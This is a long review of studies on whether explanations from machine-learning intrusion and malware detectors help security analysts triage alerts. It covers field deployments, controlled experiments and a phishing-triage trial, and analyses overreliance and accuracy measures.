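Eriksson and Grov asked participants to discuss two versions of an alert about a port scan, in which an attacker tries many ports on a machine to find out which services it runs. One version came from a rule in Suricata, a widely used open-source IDS, that fires when a single address sends more than 50 connection requests in a second. The other came from a small neural network they had trained on a public set of network records. Participants discussed the neural network's alert without an explanation, with a LIME explanation and with a SHAP explanation. Each explanation came with a table of the three highest-scoring features and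 a short text on what those features might mean.

Participants found the rule's alert detailed and easy to understand. SHAP and LIME drew attention to parts of the data that analysts normally ignore. One participant said the explanations showed features "I never would have thought of checking" and would speed up the work. But participants generally didn't think either type of alert saved time, and they didn't think the explanations gave them enough information to make a decision.

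An unfamiliar feature may be a real sign of an attack or only a quirk of the training data. One of SHAP's top three features was a "time to live" of 254, the number of further hops a packet could make before a router discarded it. That number depends mainly on the sender's operating system and how many routers the packet has already crossed. It may therefore reflect how a laboratory generated the attacks, as the start time did in the botnet model that Nadeem and colleagues examined. If so, an analyst who checked it first would start with a feature that doesn't help identify real attacks. The interviews didn't test this, because participants gave opinions rather than deciding real cases.

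Many analysts wanted to understand the model better than SHAP and LIME allowed, although the researchers had expected them to want as little detail about it as possible. Participants also wanted each alert to include the past precision of the rule or model that produced it. In triage, this would give the analyst a starting estimate of the chance that the alert is real.

### Next steps or model internals?

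Rastogi and colleagues found less interest in details about the model. Their interviewees had between one and seven years of SOC experience, and most worked in Tier 1 or Tier 2. During triage they looked first for a short summary, signs of a known attack and a recommended next step. One said that "diving into deep algorithm explanations slows me down". They also wanted facts about their own organisation, such as how important a machine was or whether a similar incident had happened before. The Tier 3 analysts were more interested in how the model worked, but there were only four of them.

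These findings seem to conflict with those of Eriksson and Grov, but the two groups may have been thinking about different moments. Someone new to a detector has good reason to ask how it works and how often it is right, but doesn't need the answers repeated with every alert. A training session or a page of documentation could answer those questions without adding a list of features to hundreds of alerts. The setting probably mattered too, since people aren't working through a queue of alerts during an interview.

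In the January 2026 study *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, 24 participants compared explanation formats. They called confidence on its own "helpful but insufficient". Written rationales were quick to read, but several practitioners hesitated to trust them. Participants praised counterfactuals as a way to test whether the AI's logic matched the analyst's own. They liked having several formats together if they could choose how much detail to see.

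More worryingly, Rastogi and colleagues found that participants would accept less accurate outputs if the explanations seemed relevant and came with evidence. One analyst reasoned that extra information that was only 60% accurate could still save time in about 60% of cases, and that analysts would learn from experience when it was wrong.

This reasoning leaves out the cost of the other 40%. With the earlier invented figures of $10 for a review and $100,000 for a missed attack, skipping the review on 60% of 10,000 alerts saves $60,000, so one extra missed attack would more than cancel the saving. Experience may not help much, because analysts seldom hear about the attacks they wrongly dismissed.

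The paper also proposes a "trust–explainability curve", on which trust rises with a moderate amount of explanation and falls when there is too much. To draw it, the researchers sorted interview statements by the levels of detail and trust they expressed, then averaged the trust scores. The curve is a reasonable summary of what people said, but the explanation that produces the most trust won't necessarily produce the most correct decisions.

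The same paper reports a small test in which analysts triaged ten alerts using ordinary explanations or ones adapted to their role. With the adapted explanations, average triage time fell from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes, and a standard measure of mental workload fell by 18%. Analysts' trust matched the model's confidence 82% of the time, up from 64%, but this measure also counts trust in a wrong verdict as a match if the model was confident. The paper doesn't say how many analysts took part or how many alerts they classified correctly.

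### What the Navy analysts said and did

Oesch and colleagues could compare their participants' opinions with their performance. They counted a "false conclusion" whenever an analyst mistook benign activity for malicious activity. The average rate of false conclusions was 57% with Situ, the tool that scored unusual network behaviour, and 28% with the commercial malware detector.

Yet when the researchers asked the analysts whether they would use Situ in their own SOC, every comment was positive, and the comments about the malware detector were nearly as favourable. The analysts liked being able to explore an attack while it was happening. That is a good reason to want a tool, but their enthusiasm did not reliably indicate how accurately they used it.

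The researchers introduced the analysts to the tools, but only one analyst later claimed to understand how Situ calculated its scores. That analyst identified four attack actions with Situ, the most of anyone, and had the lowest rate of false conclusions, at 43%. This fits the idea that understanding a detector helps, but the result comes from only one person, who also had the highest rate of false conclusions with the malware detector.

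Understanding the model probably matters more for some tools than for others. An analyst can act on a malware detector's verdict about a file without knowing how the detector reached it, whereas an anomaly score requires more interpretation. Even the malware detector's confidence level was confusing, because it was always 100%. One analyst found this suspicious and asked why anyone should trust the score.

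### The Sandia deployment

In the study at Sandia, *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations*, Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues (2022) followed an established team of eleven analysts at a large organisation and recorded what they did in their ordinary work. The analysts took week-long turns as the main person responsible for incidents.

A classifier examined files, such as PDFs and documents containing macros (small embedded programs), and labelled them malicious, benign or uncertain. Other software removed obvious malware, so the analysts got the harder cases, often with conflicting results from different detectors. Analysts decided whether to promote each alert to an "event" for further investigation.

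The verdict appeared in the incident-tracking system, where the analysts did most of their triage. The explanation was in a separate file-scanning program, inside a menu that the analyst had to expand. It used TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for models built from decision trees. The ten most influential features were shown as bars, red for features that pushed the score towards malicious and green for those that pushed it towards benign. The analysts already had another explanation display, which was less well organised.

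The researchers added code that recorded clicks and mouse movements, and combined these records with the existing logs. This let them observe the analysts without interrupting them. The classifier raised 2,834 alerts during the study, and analysts promoted 17 of them.

| | Before the new tool | After the new tool |
|---|---|---|
| Days of logs | 36 | 43 |
| Promoted events | 9 | 8 |
| Events where someone opened an explanation | 2 (22%) | 2 (25%) |
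| Events where the analyst disagreed with the classifier | 0 | 1 |

An alert could be promoted without being a real attack. The classifier had labelled 11 of the 17 files benign, and the analysts agreed on 10 of those. The other file was the only recorded disagreement between an analyst and the classifier. An explanation might be most useful in a case like this, but nobody opened the one for that file.

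The researchers also found that events for which someone had viewed an explanation stayed open for an average of 85 minutes before the new tool and 724 minutes after it. Each average covers only two events, and one of the later events stayed open for about 23 hours, so the comparison isn't useful for judging speed.

The team sent all eleven analysts a 16-item questionnaire to measure trust and satisfaction, and one analyst completed it. An earlier paper on the same deployment, *Considerations for Deploying xAI Tools in the Wild* (Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues, 2021), reports that the analysts had received several reminders.

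### Why the researchers called their assumption a "false premise"

Nyre-Yu and colleagues at Sandia concluded that they had started from "a false premise" in assuming that analysts would triage alerts better if they understood the model's reasons. The analysts already seemed to trust the classifier enough to use its verdict alongside their other evidence, though the team had expected them to be sceptical and thought explanations would reassure them.

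That other evidence was usually more useful for the decision analysts had to make. They could look at the file itself, or at displays that developers had built from analysts' feedback. The bars could show which features had raised the score, while the file might contain the malicious code. The classifier was also only one of several detectors, so studying how it reached a score wasn't necessarily a good use of time. The researchers point out that following the same steps for every alert, whichever detector raised it, may even make decisions more consistent and less biased.

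To read the explanation, analysts also had to leave the main system, open the file in another program and expand a menu. Checking the model wasn't their job. A largely separate group maintained it, and the analysts weren't interested in doing that group's work.

Analysts look for explanations of the evidence. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) describes a ten-month study by Singh and colleagues of 45 analysts who had access to GPT-4. The analysts used it mainly to interpret commands, scripts and data from machines, not to make decisions for them. Thurner and colleagues cite a finding from the same research group that 31% of analysts' queries were about understanding commands. The answers to such queries are about the attack, not the detector. The companion in *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) likewise gathers context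 about an alert from a SOC's other tools.

### The people who did want explanations

After the deployment, Nyre-Yu and colleagues interviewed three people who helped maintain the classifier. One had helped create the underlying models and looked for new threats for them to cover. Another also worked as an analyst and tried to make the model more usable. The third built and trained the classifiers and updated them every week or month.

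Maintainers first find wrong or borderline verdicts. They then decide whether each file is really malicious, sometimes by repeating the original investigation, and whether to add it to the training data. An explanation can help because it may show that the model relies on a misleading feature or lacks a useful one. Finding such a fault can help a maintainer improve the model's verdicts on thousands of later files, whereas an analyst uses an explanation to close a single alert.

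The maintainers were interested in the tool but wanted many changes. All three said it should show the model's confidence. They also wanted a way to find similar files and clearer feature names, since even a security expert might struggle with "pdf text keyword view". They wanted to see what had triggered each feature, such as the relevant part of a PDF. The analysts could have used that too, because it is evidence about the file.

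Another request was for the total contribution of all the features, because the ten largest can mislead. Suppose the ten features shown add 0.30 to the malware score and the hidden ones subtract 0.35. The chart would suggest malware, even though the features together pushed the score towards benign.

The interviews also showed that the main maintainer trusted the analysts' decisions more than the model's, but the analysts tended to agree with the model. If an analyst accepts a wrong verdict and the maintainer then treats that decision as the correct label, the model's mistake could end up in its training data. The maintainers investigate some files again, which gives them a chance to catch such mistakes.

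The researchers interviewed only three people, in very different roles, and warn against generalising from these findings. Still, the difference between the groups follows from their daily work, and it gives a SOC a practical reason to put detailed SHAP charts in the maintainers' tools rather than in the triage queue.

### Poor placement, missed training or too few events?

Morris (2022), in slides for *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations*, acknowledges that the analysts may have used the explanations less because they had to switch programs to see them. Ndichu and colleagues also list weak integration with analysts' tools among the main barriers to explainable AI.

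According to the logs, there was only one of the eight later events in which nobody opened the scanning program. In the other seven, analysts apparently had the right program open but expanded the explanation only twice. Switching programs therefore can't fully explain why they rarely expanded it. The menu may still have been easy to overlook.

Analysts did use the investigation tool that Kersten and colleagues tested, which was part of the alert software. But it gave them information about the event, whereas Sandia's tool explained the model. Because the tools differed in both placement and content, comparing them can't show which mattered more. A better test would show, beside the verdict, a one-line model explanation for some alerts, evidence about the file for others, and neither for the rest.

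Missed training may also explain why some analysts didn't use the tool. The researchers held only one day of training, and some analysts said they didn't use the tool because they couldn't attend. Missed training can't explain why people rarely opened the older explanations, unless they had never learned about those either. The older display was also harder to use, so its low use doesn't prove that analysts would ignore a good one.

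The small number of events is the biggest problem for any claim about the new tool's effect. For 2 openings in 8 events, a 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 3% to 65%. Even if the new tool had doubled or halved the rate of use, the study would probably not have detected the change. The events also weren't fully independent, because they came from one team whose members worked together.

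The results are stronger evidence of how this team worked than of how SOCs work in general. The analysts made their decisions mostly without model explanations, both before and after the new tool arrived. The logs and the researchers' later enquiries both support this, and the division of work between analysts and maintainers plausibly explains it. Another SOC with different tools could get a different result.

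### What the study can't show about accuracy

The 2022 paper's data don't show whether explanations improved the accuracy of analysts' decisions, although its abstract states that they did not. Measuring accuracy would have required knowing which files were really malicious. The paper instead reports whether analysts agreed with the classifier, and accepting a wrong verdict counts as agreement. Analysts opened an explanation in only four events. They agreed with the classifier in three, and in the fourth the classifier was uncertain.

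The detailed results also leave out the 2,817 alerts analysts didn't promote. If one of those alerts was a real attack, the 17 events wouldn't include the mistake or any explanation the analyst read before closing the alert.

The claims about trust have a similar problem. The 2021 paper's abstract describes the explanations as "increasing trust", while the 2022 version describes them only as "intended to increase trust". The later wording is better because a single completed questionnaire can't show that trust rose.

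## Do explanations make analysts' decisions more accurate?

Unlike the Sandia team, researchers who run controlled experiments choose the alerts and know the right answers, so they can count analysts' mistakes. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* notes that there is little experimental evidence on how different displays affect analysts' decisions.

The results so far are mixed. Explanations raised average accuracy in an experiment on drone alerts but made no measurable difference in a larger one on malicious web domains. In a 2010 experiment, they helped with one kind of display and hurt with another. Even in the drone experiment, people who had explanations were more likely to give up a correct judgement when the model contradicted it.

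### Checking a drone detector's verdicts

Nguyen and colleagues split 57 people equally into three groups and asked them to check the verdicts of a model that uses network traffic and flight data to detect attacks on drones. The first group saw only the model's verdict. The second had a dashboard with SHAP values, counterfactuals, charts of how each feature generally affects the model's output, and a tool for changing an alert's features to see how the verdict changed. The third could type questions to a chatbot, which ran the same explanation methods and summarised the results in prose.

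All participants judged the same 20 alerts, and the researchers recorded each person's decision before and after they used the interface. The researchers picked the alerts by hand so that the model was right on 14 and wrong on six. They included wrong verdicts with high confidence and correct verdicts with low confidence, so that participants couldn't just trust the model whenever its confidence was high.

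| Average per participant | Verdict alone | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Agreement with the model | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Switched to the model's verdict after disagreeing at first | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |

Accuracy was 12 percentage points higher with the dashboard than with the verdict alone, and 9 points higher with the chatbot. But relative self-reliance fell steeply. It measures how often reviewers keep a right answer when the model is wrong, which a SOC needs them to do.

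### What the self-reliance score measures

Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers only the alerts on which a person's first judgement was right and the model's verdict was wrong:

RSR = times the person kept the right answer / times the person was right at first and the model was wrong

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the opposite case:

RAIR = times the person switched to the right answer / times the person was wrong at first and the model was right

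Both measures come from Schemmer and colleagues, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces their definitions. Suppose the model is wrong on six alerts and a participant's first judgement is right on four of them. If the participant keeps two of those four answers, RSR is 0.5. The other two alerts don't count, because the participant made the same mistake as the model. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that researchers can't infer reliance when the person and the AI agree from the start.

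*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. This requires high scores on both relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR). Someone who accepts every verdict scores 1 on RAIR and 0 on RSR, while someone who never changes their mind scores the reverse.

In the drone experiment, participants who saw only the verdict kept a correct first answer 57% of the time on average when the verdict was wrong, compared with 29% in the dashboard group and 11% in the chatbot group. Each participant's score is noisy. It is based on at most six alerts, and usually fewer, because only alerts that the participant first judged correctly count. The scores also vary nearly as widely as they would if every one were 0 or 1, so many probably depend on only one or two alerts.

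The test statistic that Nguyen and colleagues report for the difference in RSR between the groups, 38.26, also looks too high. With 57 independent scores and the published averages and spreads, it should be about 10.5, so the test may have treated several scores from one participant as if they came from different people. A value of 10.5 would still be unlikely to arise by chance (p is about 0.005), but the gap between the dashboard and the chatbot could easily be chance. The experiment is therefore better evidence that explanations lowered self-reliance than that a chatbot is worse than a dashboard.

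Other research makes the general pattern more believable. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review, describes an experiment where explanations affected RAIR but had no significant effect on RSR. In a comparison not specific to security, He and Aishwarya (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, found clear overreliance with both a dashboard and a conversational interface, and the overreliance was greater when a language model ran the conversation. They suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people think they understand the system better than they do. The drone participants' ratings fit this idea weakly. The chatbot group rated its explanations slightly more useful than the dashboard group did (4.10 against 3.90), but its self-rated understanding was only 0.10 higher and its decisions were no more accurate.

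All the participants in the drone study had experience with AI or machine learning, but it isn't clear from the paper whether any were working analysts. They were auditing alerts after the event. Analysts on the job might be less likely than these participants to abandon a correct answer if they know the network well, and more likely to if they have many alerts waiting.

### How accuracy can rise while people resist fewer mistakes

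Nguyen and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for the model's right and wrong verdicts. But if each participant either accepted or rejected the verdict, we can calculate both figures from the averages.

Let x be the number of correct verdicts a person accepted and y the number of wrong ones. With the verdict alone, people agreed with the model on 74% of 20 alerts, so x + y = 14.8. They were right on 62%, or 12.4 alerts, which consist of the correct verdicts they accepted and the wrong ones they rejected, so x + (6 − y) = 12.4. Solving the two equations gives x = 10.6 and y = 4.2. The same calculation for the other groups gives:

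| Average per participant | Verdict alone | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts accepted, out of 14 | 10.6 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| Wrong verdicts accepted, out of 6 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.8 |

By these figures, all of the gain in accuracy came from alerts that the model got right. The dashboard group accepted as many wrong verdicts as the group without explanations, and the chatbot group accepted slightly more.

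The dashboard group's RSR halved, but the number of wrong verdicts it accepted stayed the same. This is possible because RSR leaves out people who agreed with a wrong verdict at first. Some of them may have spotted the mistake after using the dashboard, which would offset the people who abandoned a right answer. The groups may also have started with different numbers of right answers. So the dashboard probably neither increased nor reduced the number of wrong verdicts people accepted overall.

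Average accuracy can hide all this because it gives more weight to whichever kind of verdict is more common. If the model is right on a share q of alerts, and people are right on a share a of those and a share b of the rest, then

accuracy = q × a + (1 − q) × b.

When people had the chatbot instead of the verdict alone, their accuracy rose from 76% to 93% in cases where the model was right, but fell from 30% to 20% where it was wrong. With the model right in 70% of cases, their overall accuracy rose from 62% to 71%.

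Average accuracy is less informative when the model is better. Suppose people behaved in the same way with a model that was right on 99% of alerts. For every 1,000 alerts, the chatbot group would make about 170 more correct decisions than the group without explanations and accept one more of the model's mistakes, so its average accuracy would be about 17 percentage points higher. But if each extra correct decision saved a $10 review and the extra mistake was a missed attack costing $100,000 (the invented figures from earlier), the SOC would save $1,700 and lose $100,000.

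### Would the model have done better alone?

In the drone experiment, the model was right on 14 of the 20 alerts, so a participant who accepted every verdict would have scored 0.70. People who saw only the verdict scored 0.62. The chatbot group scored about the same as the model, and the dashboard group beat it by less than one alert in 20.

Two thirds of the rise from 0.62 to 0.74 only brought people up to the 0.70 accuracy of the model they were supposed to be checking, so that part may not reflect better human judgement. The model scored 0.70 because of the alerts the researchers chose, and it was right on 81% of its ordinary test data. If the study had used the ordinary mix of alerts and people had behaved the same way, the dashboard group would also have scored about 0.81.

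*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares a human-AI team with the person alone, the AI alone, and a benchmark that combines the information from both as well as possible. A team has "complementary performance" when its members compensate for each other's mistakes. In the drone experiment, a perfect reviewer would have accepted all 14 correct verdicts and rejected all six wrong ones. The dashboard group averaged 14.8 right decisions out of 20. Accepting every verdict would have given 14, so checking the model added only 0.8 right decisions on average, out of a possible six.

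Accuracy justifies an analyst's time only if the analyst and model together are more accurate than the model alone. Even if they aren't, a SOC may have other good reasons to keep a person in charge, such as needing someone with the authority to disconnect a server.

### Four formats, but none without an explanation

For *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Mona Rajhans collected opinions and measured how accurately the 24 participants classified alerts with each of four explanation formats. Half were security analysts and half were graduate students with a background in IT security. Each participant sorted 16 simulated alerts, four per format, into real threats, benign anomalies and false positives. Two senior analysts had checked the correct answers beforehand.

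| Format | Accuracy | Time per task | Workload (0–100) | Trust (0–100) | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 s | 37.5 | 54.2 | 12% |
| Written rationale | 71% | 16.7 s | 42.1 | 62.7 | 18% |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 s | 58.3 | 71.4 | 19% |
| Hybrid | 82% | 19.1 s | 49.6 | 77.9 | 23% |

The hybrid format showed a confidence bar and a written rationale that participants could open. Participants made 96 decisions with each format, so the rise in accuracy from 65% to 82% means about 79 correct decisions instead of 62. That is a large difference, and the extra time was less than a second per task. The difference between the hybrid and the counterfactual wasn't statistically significant.

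Rajhans tested no condition without explanations, so the experiment can't show that any of the four formats is better than the AI's verdict alone. The confidence display comes closest to that condition, but a confidence bar can itself change people's decisions. If participants would have scored 85% with the verdict alone, all four formats lowered their scores. The paper also doesn't report the AI's accuracy. If the AI was right on 90% of the alerts, even the hybrid group would have done better by accepting every verdict.

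Participants changed their minds most often with the hybrid. The paper calls these changes "justified", but it defines a reversal as any change of judgement after reading the explanation, which would include switching from a right answer to a wrong one. Accuracy also rose, so many of the changes were presumably improvements. However, the paper doesn't give separate results for cases where the AI was wrong, so the hybrid could have the same weakness as the drone interfaces.

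The paper calls the "trust" column above "trust calibration", but the scores come from a questionnaire on how much participants trusted the system. Calibrated trust is high when the AI is right and low when it is wrong, so measuring it requires comparing trust in those two situations. A participant who trusted every recommendation completely would score near 100 on the questionnaire but have no calibration. Rajhans sensibly writes that the goal should be appropriate trust rather than the most trust possible, but this questionnaire can't distinguish between the two.

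Rajhans also found that novices sometimes accepted written rationales uncritically. The paper still recommends giving junior analysts written rationales first and then counterfactuals. Since junior analysts do much of the triage, researchers should test this advice by checking what junior analysts do when the rationale is wrong.

### ContextBuddy and the choice of features

Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBuddy*, tested an assistant that chooses which groups of features, such as packet counts or payload information, to show for an alert. The assistant learned to choose from records of earlier investigations. Records from real analysts are scarce, so the researchers trained programs to investigate alerts and used the programs' records instead.

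The paper uses the word "analyst" in both of its evaluations, but in the larger one the analysts were programs. Each program requested groups of features, passed them to a classifier, and accepted ContextBuddy's additional suggestions if they raised the classifier's confidence. The programs' F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose by 2.5% on one public dataset and 9% on another. In around 15 cases, a program switched from a right answer to a wrong one after accepting a suggestion. These results suggest that ContextBuddy picks features that help a classifier, but they aren't evidence about people, who don't decide by comparing two confidence scores.

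The human evaluation had 13 participants, and 12 of them had never used an IDS. Each classified four alerts under each of three conditions:

| Condition | Correct | Accuracy | Time per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 34 of 52 | 65.4% | 187 s |
| Only the features ContextBuddy chose | 45 of 52 | 86.5% | 142 s |
| Free to switch between the two | 34 of 52 | 65.4% | 183 s |

The improvement was 21.1 percentage points, which the paper writes as 21.1%. People also worked faster with fewer features, so the accuracy gain didn't come from taking longer.

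All three conditions included SHAP explanations and statistics on past alerts, and the system never recommended a verdict. The experiment therefore tests whether showing people fewer features helps, and can't show whether explanations help.

Seven of the 11 extra right answers came from one type of alert, which the researchers included because the model was likely to raise false alarms on it. None of the 13 participants judged these alerts correctly when shown all the features, but 7 did when shown the selected features. This is encouraging because a second opinion is most valuable on alerts the model tends to get wrong. But each participant saw only one such alert in each condition.

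ContextBuddy alone classified 9 of the 12 alerts (75%) correctly, so people with the chosen features appear to have been more accurate than the model. However, participants saw four of those 12 alerts only in the final condition. Without those four, the model's accuracy could be anywhere from 63% (5 of 8) to 100%.

Accuracy fell back to 65.4% when participants could switch between the two views. This condition always came last in a session of up to two hours, and it used different alerts, so tiredness or harder alerts may explain some of the drop. Participants also said they were unsure what to do when the two views suggested different answers. An experienced analyst might use such a disagreement as a clue, but most of these participants had no such experience.

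They made many more mistakes with all the features than with the chosen ones, yet their average trust in the explanations was slightly higher (5.23 versus 4.95). The difference is small, but trust would have been lower with all the features if it were a good indicator of accuracy.

### A chatbot as a second opinion

Several of the same researchers ran a related experiment with GPT-4, a language model now several generations old. For *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025), they recruited 24 people who studied or researched cybersecurity but had never done intrusion detection. Participants first classified network records on their own, then new ones while talking to GPT-4. Their F1 score was 0.65 alone and 0.77 with GPT-4, while GPT-4 scored 0.67 by itself.

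Here participants working with GPT-4 did better than either did alone, possibly because they and the model made different mistakes. GPT-4 raised no false alarms but caught only half the attacks. Participants caught 59% alone and 75% with GPT-4. But the task had only four records, two for each stage. Everyone also worked alone first, so practice could account for part of the improvement.

Tariq and colleagues also counted how often participants changed their answers. In 14 cases, participants replaced a wrong answer with GPT-4's right one, and in six they kept a wrong answer although GPT-4 was right. That makes an RAIR of 14 / 20, or 0.70. In five cases, participants replaced a right answer with GPT-4's wrong one. They had few chances to make this mistake, because GPT-4 was wrong in only 13% of its responses. If that percentage refers to the study's 48 sessions, GPT-4 gave about six wrong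 answers, and participants gave up a right answer for five of them.

### A larger experiment that found no improvement

In the largest of these experiments, *You Know Why, but Still Rely* (Roch, Sievers and colleagues, 2026), 139 people with cybersecurity knowledge decided whether to block internet domains that might be malicious. Explanations didn't improve their performance, and participants who received them reported lower trust in the AI. Those participants didn't report a heavier workload, so tiredness from reading the explanations is unlikely to be why performance didn't improve.

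Participants' comments suggest that they judged the domains by their own criteria, and that seeing how the AI drew its boundaries raised doubts. This may help explain the difference from the drone experiment. People who know what a suspicious domain looks like can compare the AI's reasons with their own, but few people know what a drone's flight data looks like during an attack. People who know less have more reason to accept an explanation, whether or not it is right.

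Blocking a domain is a narrower task than investigating an intrusion alert, so the result may not carry over. Still, it makes it harder to treat the higher accuracy in the drone experiment as a general effect of explanations. Lower trust isn't necessarily bad, since people may have noticed real weaknesses in the AI. But noticing them should have helped people catch more mistakes, and overall performance didn't improve.

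### IBM's experiment with professional analysts

The question long predates today's explanation methods. In 2010, Rasmussen, Ehrlich and colleagues reported an IBM experiment in *Nimble Cybersecurity Incident Management through Visualization and Defensible Recommendations*. In it, 18 professional analysts with at least three years' experience classified alerts from a commercial SOC. They had about two minutes to assign each alert one of 11 categories and one of two priorities.

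IBM's NIMBLE software compared each alert with past ones and suggested three possible categories. It could also justify each suggestion by highlighting the parts of the alert that matched the past alert. The researchers varied whether analysts saw no suggestions, suggestions alone or suggestions with justifications, and whether the alert appeared as a diagram or a table. In half the trials, none of the suggestions was correct.

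Recommendations had no overall effect on accuracy. Justifications improved it when analysts saw the diagram and reduced it when they saw the table. The paper's abstract says the recommendations improved accuracy, but this is true only for the diagram. Analysts took longer when they had justifications, and rated them more helpful than recommendations alone (3.67 vs. 3.06 out of 5). Their confidence was similarly high in every condition.

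Accuracy was low, at 31% with the diagram and 26% with the table. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched the category and priority that another analyst had recorded when the alert first came in. An experienced participant's answer could therefore be marked wrong without being a mistake, since two competent analysts might reasonably disagree about a priority, and the original analyst might have been wrong. For privacy and experimental reasons, participants also lacked information they normally used, such as event times and the documentation for each rule.

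Ehrlich, Kirk and colleagues (2011), in *Taking advice from intelligent systems*, compared correct and incorrect recommendations in an experiment with 18 analysts using NIMBLE. According to a student's summary, *Paper Reading #32* (2011), justifications helped when one of the suggestions was correct and made no difference when none was. Analysts who valued the recommendations most were the most likely to follow them, which helped them when a suggestion was correct and hurt them when none was. A student's summary is weak evidence for the details, but the result resembles the drone experiment's, with the benefit limited to cases in which the system offered a correct answer.

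The analysts insisted that they wouldn't follow a suggestion without confirming it. One said they would discard any suggestion that didn't match a "gut feeling", but found a justification useful as a prompt to look for something they had missed. Designers hope analysts will use explanations this way, but what people say they do with advice can differ from what they do under a two-minute limit.

Experiments with only professional analysts are still unusual. Of the 55 papers with user studies that Moosmann and colleagues found in their literature review, only 14 stated that all participants were SOC professionals. The 167 security analysts in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) sorted emails rather than intrusion alerts.

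### The experiments side by side

| Study | Participants | Comparison | Accuracy | Model alone | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | 57 with AI experience | Verdict alone, dashboard, chatbot | 62%, 74%, 71% | 70% | Only six wrong verdicts |
| Rajhans | 12 analysts, 12 students | Four explanation formats | 65% to 82% | Not given | No condition without explanations |
| Singh and colleagues | 13, of whom 12 had never used an IDS | All features, chosen features, free choice | 65%, 87%, 65% | 75% | Explanations in every condition |
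| Tariq and colleagues | 24 non-analysts | Alone, with GPT-4 | F1 of 0.65, 0.77 | F1 of 0.67 | Four records, fixed order |
| Roch and colleagues | 139 with security knowledge | With and without explanations | No improvement | Not given | Domain blocking, not intrusion alerts |
| Rasmussen and colleagues | 18 professional analysts | No suggestions, suggestions, justifications | No overall difference | Not given | Past decisions served as the right answers |

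## What happens when the model calls an attack harmless?

When a model calls an attack harmless, the analyst has a reason to close the alert, and probably nobody will look at it again. Most experiments on explanations provide little evidence about this mistake. The drone study, where explanations made people more likely to abandon a correct judgement, included only six wrong verdicts of any kind.

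Microsoft tested the effect of this mistake in a randomised trial of its phishing triage agent with 167 security analysts. When the agent wrongly labelled an attack "not malicious", analysts who saw the verdict missed the attack 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts who judged the same attacks without the agent.

The trial used emails that employees had reported as suspicious, not network alerts. Analysts handle both by working through a queue and deciding which items are real attacks. But an email contains much of the evidence an analyst needs to judge it, while the two o'clock upload makes sense only alongside records from other systems. A false "harmless" verdict on a network alert may therefore be harder to catch than the ones in this trial.

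### Three groups and 25 emails

Each analyst triaged 25 emails in one of three groups:

| Group | Analysts | Order of the queue | Agent's verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 52 | Ordinary | Hidden |
| Reordered queue only | 59 | Emails the agent flagged come first | Hidden |
| Verdicts shown | 56 | Emails the agent flagged come first | Shown |

Microsoft deliberately changed some of the verdicts so that the agent appeared to mistake some attacks for harmless activity and some harmless activity for attacks. In the group that saw the verdicts, 11 of 56 members had less than a year's experience, compared with 16 of 52 in the control group, so inexperience is unlikely to explain the extra misses in the group that saw them.

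The verdict appeared on the page where analysts entered their decision, just above the question. To read the agent's reasons, they had to follow a link to a folder and open a text file. An analyst in a hurry could see the verdict without reading the reasons, much as the Sandia analysts could.

### What "6.5 times as many" measures

Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts found up to 6.5 times as many real attacks per minute as the control group, and their F1 score was 77% higher. They also spent 53% more time on malicious emails, where analysts should focus.

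The 6.5 needs some care, because it depends on how rare attacks are. The trial's measure of productivity is

real attacks found per minute = (share of emails that are malicious × chance that the analyst recognises one) / average minutes per email.

The share of malicious emails is the base rate for the control group and the agent's precision for analysts with the agent, because the calculation assumes that these analysts look only at emails the agent has flagged. If both groups were equally fast and skilled, the ratio between them would be precision divided by base rate. With an invented precision of 65% and a base rate of 10%, the ratio would be 6.5, even though no one had become better at recognising an attack.

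The formula is a reasonable measure of how productively analysts use their time, but it doesn't include the agent's recall. An agent could call half of all attacks harmless and still get the same score, as long as it flagged enough emails to keep the analysts busy.

### How often people accepted the mistake

The 29-point gap between 46% and 17% is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if each analyst had judged only one such email, the margin of error on the gap would be about 17 points either way.

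False "malicious" verdicts had no clear effect. On harmless emails that the agent had supposedly flagged, analysts in both groups were wrong about half the time (54% against 48%), and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The trial could still have missed a moderate effect, because with one email per analyst, the margin of error would be about 19 points.

Two experiments from other fields found smaller effects. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task. When an AI system gave wrong advice on easy cases, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public an estimated 18.2%. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in samples. They abandoned a correct judgement because of wrong AI advice in about 7% of assessments.

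The pathology study's 7% can't be compared directly with Microsoft's 46%. The 7% is 38 out of all 560 assessments made with AI support, including those where the advice was right. Microsoft's figure covers only attacks that the model got wrong, and it includes attacks that the analysts would have missed anyway. The pathology result is still worrying, because participants abandoned 38 correct judgements after wrong advice and corrected only 29 wrong ones after good advice. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, but it appeared to make the errors larger.

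### Why "harmless" may be more persuasive than "malicious"

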